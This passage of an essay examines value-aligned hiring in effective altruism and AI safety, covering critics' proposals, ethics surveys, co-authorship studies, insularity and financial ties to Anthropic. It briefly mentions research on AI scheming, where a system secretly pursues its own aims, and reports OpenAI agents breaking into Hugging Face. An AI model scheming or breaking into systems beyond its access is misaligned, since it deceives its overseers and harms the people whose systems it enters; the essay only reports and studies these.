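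The critics also proposed that funders pay for criticism of the movement's foundations, appoint grantmakers with a wider range of opinions, and offer more people stable jobs instead of short grants. They wanted introductory courses to include the best work on a subject, whoever wrote it. They were less sure about their idea of awarding some grants by lottery after removing the worst applications.

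Judging expertise and orthodoxy separately would take very little effort. Recruiting people who dissent is harder to do well, because it also selects applicants for their beliefs, and they would soon learn that an unusual opinion helps.

### Rival definitions

A commenter on the extract agreed that people use "value-aligned" to mean the package but said they were misusing it. By the commenter's definition, aligned people would give something up to benefit others and believe that helping more is better than helping less. Even a socialist who sabotages shipments of foreign aid would qualify, provided he thinks this helps and would switch to better causes if he learned he was wrong about their scale and tractability.

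A third participant objected that this example already assumed part of the package, because tractability is only a rough guide to how much good someone will do. A revolutionary may achieve nothing for decades and then a great deal at once, which is hard to capture in the usual estimates. The exchange supports the anonymous critics' suspicion that people bring in extra beliefs even when they try to describe only the basic values.

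The two-part definition is useful because an employer who applies it has to name the factual beliefs a job requires instead of leaving them implicit in the word "values". This is true even though no aid charity could hire the saboteur.

Worley went further in *EA is Insufficiently Value Neutral in Practice*, arguing that effective altruism should welcome anyone who effectively pursues their own idea of the good. Critics replied that people who pursue a bad cause effectively do more harm. One suggested asking whether you would rather give a million dollars to a cause or burn the money. A longtermist might think an animal charity a poor use of the money but would still rather donate it than burn it, so she could work with the charity's supporters. This test excludes people whose causes you consider harmful, but it doesn't require colleagues to rank problems in the same order.

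### An insider's partial agreement

An adviser who had worked at 80,000 Hours in various roles since 2014 agreed that heavy use of a poorly defined idea of value alignment had "some major costs", some of which he had felt himself. He suspected that colleagues doubted him because he took Nietzsche seriously, preferred to work remotely, had mostly non-EA friends, and had taken several years to accept utilitarianism, longtermism and AI safety. He thought a movement benefits when some of its members are slow to accept an argument.

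But he had no better arrangement to propose, and said he wouldn't be surprised to conclude on reflection that the current one was about right. His own career is mixed evidence, since dissent may have made his life harder but didn't permanently exclude him. He mostly left 80,000 Hours in 2015 because of concerns about its strategy and his fit with colleagues, but returned in 2017 to work nearly full time for about four years.

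Other critics reported worse treatment. *Doing EA Better*, written anonymously by about ten people, said that Cremer and her co-author Luke Kemp lost friends, collaborators and mentors over a paper criticizing how effective altruists study existential risk. It also said that senior people had tried to stop that paper's publication, mostly for fear of offending funders. This is one side's account, but the group evidently expected some penalty for signing their names. A defender of the movement replied that members often ignore radical critics because their arguments are weak, and that no movement could be expected to be enthusiastic about funding people for calling it morally corrupt.

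Prominent effective altruists wrote to the anonymous critics within about a week to discuss possible changes. *Project on organizational reforms in EA* (Wise 2023) describes a project that Wise, who worked at CEA, ran that year with Ozzie Gooen of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute and Sam Donald of Open Philanthropy, with advice from about a dozen others. People inside the movement know best which reforms are practical, but outsiders are better placed to find problems that insiders overlook.

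### Measuring uniformity

Cremer's best data came from surveys of effective altruists, whose views on ethics she compared with those of professional philosophers. Consequentialists judge actions by their results, deontologists by duties and rules, and virtue ethicists by the character the actions express.

| | Consequentialism | Deontology | Virtue ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 23% | 25% | 18% |
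| Effective altruists, 2014 | 69% | 2% | 5% |
| Effective altruists, 2015 | 69% | 3% | 5% |
| Effective altruists, 2017 | 64% | 4% | 5% |
| Effective altruists, 2019 | 81% | 3% | 7% |

These differences are large, but a movement devoted to getting the best results was always likely to attract consequentialists. Hiring can't explain the differences, since most members don't work for the movement. Given these figures, though, an employer that recruited only from the membership would get mostly consequentialists even if no interviewer asked about ethics. Cremer acknowledged that there was little data on whether members also think alike in other ways.

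Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied how the AI safety community forms and sustains itself by examining four of its activities: career advice and online forums, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They concluded that several overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk had merged into one community whose recruitment and research reinforce each other. They illustrated this with an imaginary student who joins a club, reads its books, follows its forums and takes a job building language models, guided throughout by the same circle of people.

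The study is qualitative and deliberately excludes most discussion of parallel communities, such as AI ethics. It can therefore explain how people might come to share beliefs, but it can't show that AI safety is more uniform than a field like macroeconomics. If its account is right, much of the influence on people's beliefs comes before they apply for a job.

The largest quantitative study is Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025). They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences, published between 2020 and 2025, for terms associated with safety or with AI ethics, which concentrates on present harms such as bias. They then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers, leaving 6,442 papers by 20,690 people. They labelled each paper by its mix of safety and ethics terms, and each author by their papers, and mapped co-authorship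 among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

One study found that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors of the same type. Of the collaborations involving a safety specialist, 73.5% were with another safety specialist, and the equivalent figure for ethics specialists was 68.2%. A chain of five or fewer co-author links connected 16.9% of pairs made up of a safety specialist and an ethics specialist, compared with the 21.5% expected if the labels had been random.

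The 83.1% is less impressive than it sounds, because the authors' labels depend on their collaborations. Suppose Ana has published only on safety and Ben only on ethics, and they write a paper together. Whatever terms the paper contains, at least one of them now has a mixed record. So under the method Roytburg and Miller describe, no pure safety author can have written with a pure ethics author. Comparing with random labels doesn't remove this problem, because random labels allow such pairs.

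Roytburg and Miller's own counts also suggest a less divided field. In the network, 51% of authors had a mixed record. The most connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest routes between the two camps, compared with 52.9% with random labels. Roytburg and Miller present the 58% as a sign of fragility, but most co-author networks probably depend on a few prolific people.

The study also doesn't measure hiring. It has no information on who is an effective altruist or which employers ask about values, and it leaves out forum posts and reports, where the movement's researchers often publish their work. At most, it shows that safety and ethics researchers work together somewhat less than they might, which could happen even if every employer hired on skill alone.

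### What else could have made the field uniform

AI safety may look closed to outsiders partly because outsiders dismissed the subject and stayed away. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* quotes David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, who says that until recently most academics considered work on existential risk "very fringe". Philosophy and computer science departments won't hire people to study a subject they think is silly. Those people then set up their own institutes, publish on their own forums, and recruit from the few others who take the subject seriously.

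This history also gives value-aligned hiring its best defence against Cremer's argument. Fifteen years ago, an employer seeking a representative set of expert opinions would have hired mostly people who thought safety research pointless. Naomi Saphra of Harvard now calls it a "super, super hot topic" among students. The outsiders changed their minds, so the insular group judged the subject's importance better than the wider profession did, though this doesn't show that the group is right about which research to do.

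Funding and geography have the same effect. Transformer reported that Coefficient Giving alone had given more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI since January 2024. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, so the magazine was criticizing a network it depends on. Government agencies have shown little interest in funding alignment research, and nonprofits have few other sources of money. The field is concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where researchers, funders and company staff share offices and flats and are sometimes romantically involved. One partner may then be evaluating the other's product, which seldom happens among academics, though they often marry each other too.

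Researchers also avoid outsiders to save time. Alex Altair, vetting applicants for a small research team, said it was far easier to take someone he already knew than to investigate a stranger. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, thought a three-month wait for a conference was too long for such a fast-moving field. When Krueger asked researchers outside academia why they didn't publish in the usual places, they said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, or that they were too busy.

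Hiring managers rely heavily on referrals, but an example suggests that referrals alone would make an organization's staff less uniform over time. Suppose 90% of the founding staff are effective altruists. They recommend all of the first round of recruits, who recommend the second, and so on. Of the people an effective altruist would recommend, 80% are also effective altruists, compared with 20% of those an outsider would recommend. The last column adds a values screen that outsiders are half as likely to pass as effective altruists.

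| Share of recruits who are effective altruists | Referrals alone | Referrals and a values screen |
|---|---|---|
| First round | 74% | 85% |
| Second round | 64% | 83% |
| Third round | 59% | 82% |

Referrals alone preserve some of the founders' uniformity, but each round of hiring is more mixed than the last. With the values screen, the mix hardly changes after the first round. Researchers could look for this difference by comparing successive recruits at organizations with and without a values interview, but nobody seems to have done so. The organizations would have to advertise in the same places, because an employer that attracts mainly effective altruists could stay uniform without any screen.

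Effective altruists may also think less alike than hiring managers believe. In a discussion of hiring on the movement's forum, one participant guessed that about half of the similarity managers perceive among effective altruists is shared jargon. The other thought members do bring useful ways of thinking. If the first is right, managers who prefer members are passing over outside talent and getting less agreement in return than they expect.

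### Signs of missed mistakes

Cremer argued that value alignment would lead to mistakes as well as uniformity. One possible example is mechanistic interpretability, a branch of the interpretability research that many MATS fellows took up. Researchers in natural language processing told the publication Transformer that newcomers to the field didn't engage with mainstream conferences and kept rediscovering existing methods. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, blamed the field's popularity on the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and grantmakers close to them.

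But academics joined in too. Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote that students needed advisers, funders needed people to fund, and there was free pizza. Those incentives could have drawn in someone who didn't care at all about existential risk. Google DeepMind, whose safety team hires for mission alignment, later cut back some of its interpretability work, so the team could evidently change course, whether or not it did so soon enough.

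A second example is research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims. Another group of researchers compared this work with experiments from about 50 years ago that seemed to show apes using language. The ape researchers had wanted to find language and read too much into the animals' behavior. The critics noted that most papers on scheming came from a small, tight-knit group of people who expect powerful AI soon. They asked for stricter methods but didn't say that the danger was imaginary. In this case the shared belief plausibly affects how people interpret ambiguous results, which is closer to what Cremer described than a fashion for interpretability is.

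### Disagreement within the field

People in AI safety argue about when AGI will arrive, whether governments should stop development, and whether a decent person can work at an AI company. They would presumably argue less if the field had lost the ability to disagree. These arguments affect practical decisions. For instance, someone who expects AGI in two years has little reason to train doctoral students.

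Effective altruists argue especially openly about Anthropic. Some have asked on their own forum why the movement stays friendly with a company that is advancing AI. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy before joining Anthropic, answers that if the company withdrew, several competitors who don't worry about the risks would be delighted and would find recruiting easier. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls Anthropic "a frustrating company" that has taken brave and costly stands but still has an inadequate safety culture. He thought a leaked AI bill that Anthropic had drafted was not clearly better than no law, because it would have overridden so many state laws.

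Cremer had allowed for some open disagreement, since she thought people welcomed minor disagreements and punished deep ones. But a critic can use that distinction to call any permitted disagreement minor, and whether to ban a technology is a major question. Still, most people on both sides of these arguments agree that AI could cause a catastrophe fairly soon, and a values screen is most likely to have removed people who doubt that.

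The treatment of people who hold the unpopular view would be a fairer test. Matthew Barnett, who left Epoch to co-found Mechanize, says that slowing AI down has become a "sacred" value that unites effective altruists more than their stated principles do. The reaction to his company was fierce, though his critics also objected to what he was building. Agreement may also look stronger than it is because people repeat what respected colleagues think. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) tried to avoid this by asking participants to reason from their own picture of the world and not defer to others.

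Uniformity can hurt a group politically even if its beliefs are right. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, which opens with a March 2026 protest outside Anthropic's office, argues that the field may not get what it wants without a broader base. Voters who worry about their jobs don't need to accept longtermism to support regulation. Campaign groups have a particular reason to hire people who can talk to those voters, and these hires may not know the movement well enough to pass a test of familiarity with it.

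### Financial ties to AI companies

In November 2026 the criticism shifted from shared beliefs to shared interests. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) argued that the movement had become too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. He wanted humanists to lead the opposition instead.

Effective altruism has extensive links to Anthropic. Three of the movement's largest funders, Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, were early investors in the company. Zachary Robinson, the head of CEA, has been a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can in theory exercise considerable control over the company. Anthropic still publicly distances itself from the movement. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) describes Dario Amodei as a key figure in the movement's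 early days who now denies any link to it.

People also move from funders to AI companies. When Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, he showed his announcement to the communications staff of both before publishing it, though he says he was speaking only for himself. This was a normal courtesy to two employers, but readers who want to know what a former funder really thinks of an AI company may wonder what he left out.

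Future donations may matter more than past ones. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of theirs. In a discussion of Carlsmith's move, someone who had helped colleagues plan their giving said that Anthropic matches fairly early employees' donations three to one, on up to half of their shares, and later employees' donations one to one, on up to a quarter.

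If an early Anthropic employee with shares worth $10 million gives away half, Anthropic adds $15 million, so charities receive $20 million and the employee keeps $5 million. If the company pays its part in shares and the price halves before the gift, the charities lose $10 million and the employee loses $2.5 million. Nonprofits that hope for such gifts therefore have a larger stake in Anthropic's success than the donor does, and they have reason to be polite about the company even if no donor asks them to be.

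Value-aligned hiring helped to create this dependence. Engineers with no interest in charity would have become just as rich at Anthropic, but AI safety groups would not be waiting for their money. Stan's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) estimates that $40 billion a year in giving depends on two companies' IPOs. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) criticizes the movement for increasingly giving its money to other effective altruists. It mentions that Manifund, a fundraising body in the movement, hired Caroline Ellison, a former executive convicted over the FTX fraud. The decision caused an uproar, so at least some members don't think belonging to the community excuses everything.

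The best answer to Williams is that the movement's money and people do oppose AI companies. Stan reports that Redwood Research, which has a $36 million grant and gets funding from Coefficient Giving, investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Many employees made rich by their shares signed the July 2026 statement on controlling the pace of AI development. Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* (2026), a hostile account, expects them to use their wealth to act on their fears about AI. The Trump administration accuses the movement of being too hostile to AI. Nolan describes the split between Anthropic and its former allies as "acrimonious", which suggests that those allies are not afraid to offend the company.

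This is a good reply to the claim that the movement can't criticize AI companies, but a weaker one to the claim that the movement can't stop them. OpenAI is Anthropic's main competitor, so a donor with Anthropic shares loses nothing when a nonprofit embarrasses OpenAI. We would learn more by seeing whether such donors fund an equally tough investigation of Anthropic or a campaign to ban the systems it plans to build. They could make such funding easier by selling their shares on a fixed schedule and letting people who own none decide which critics to fund.
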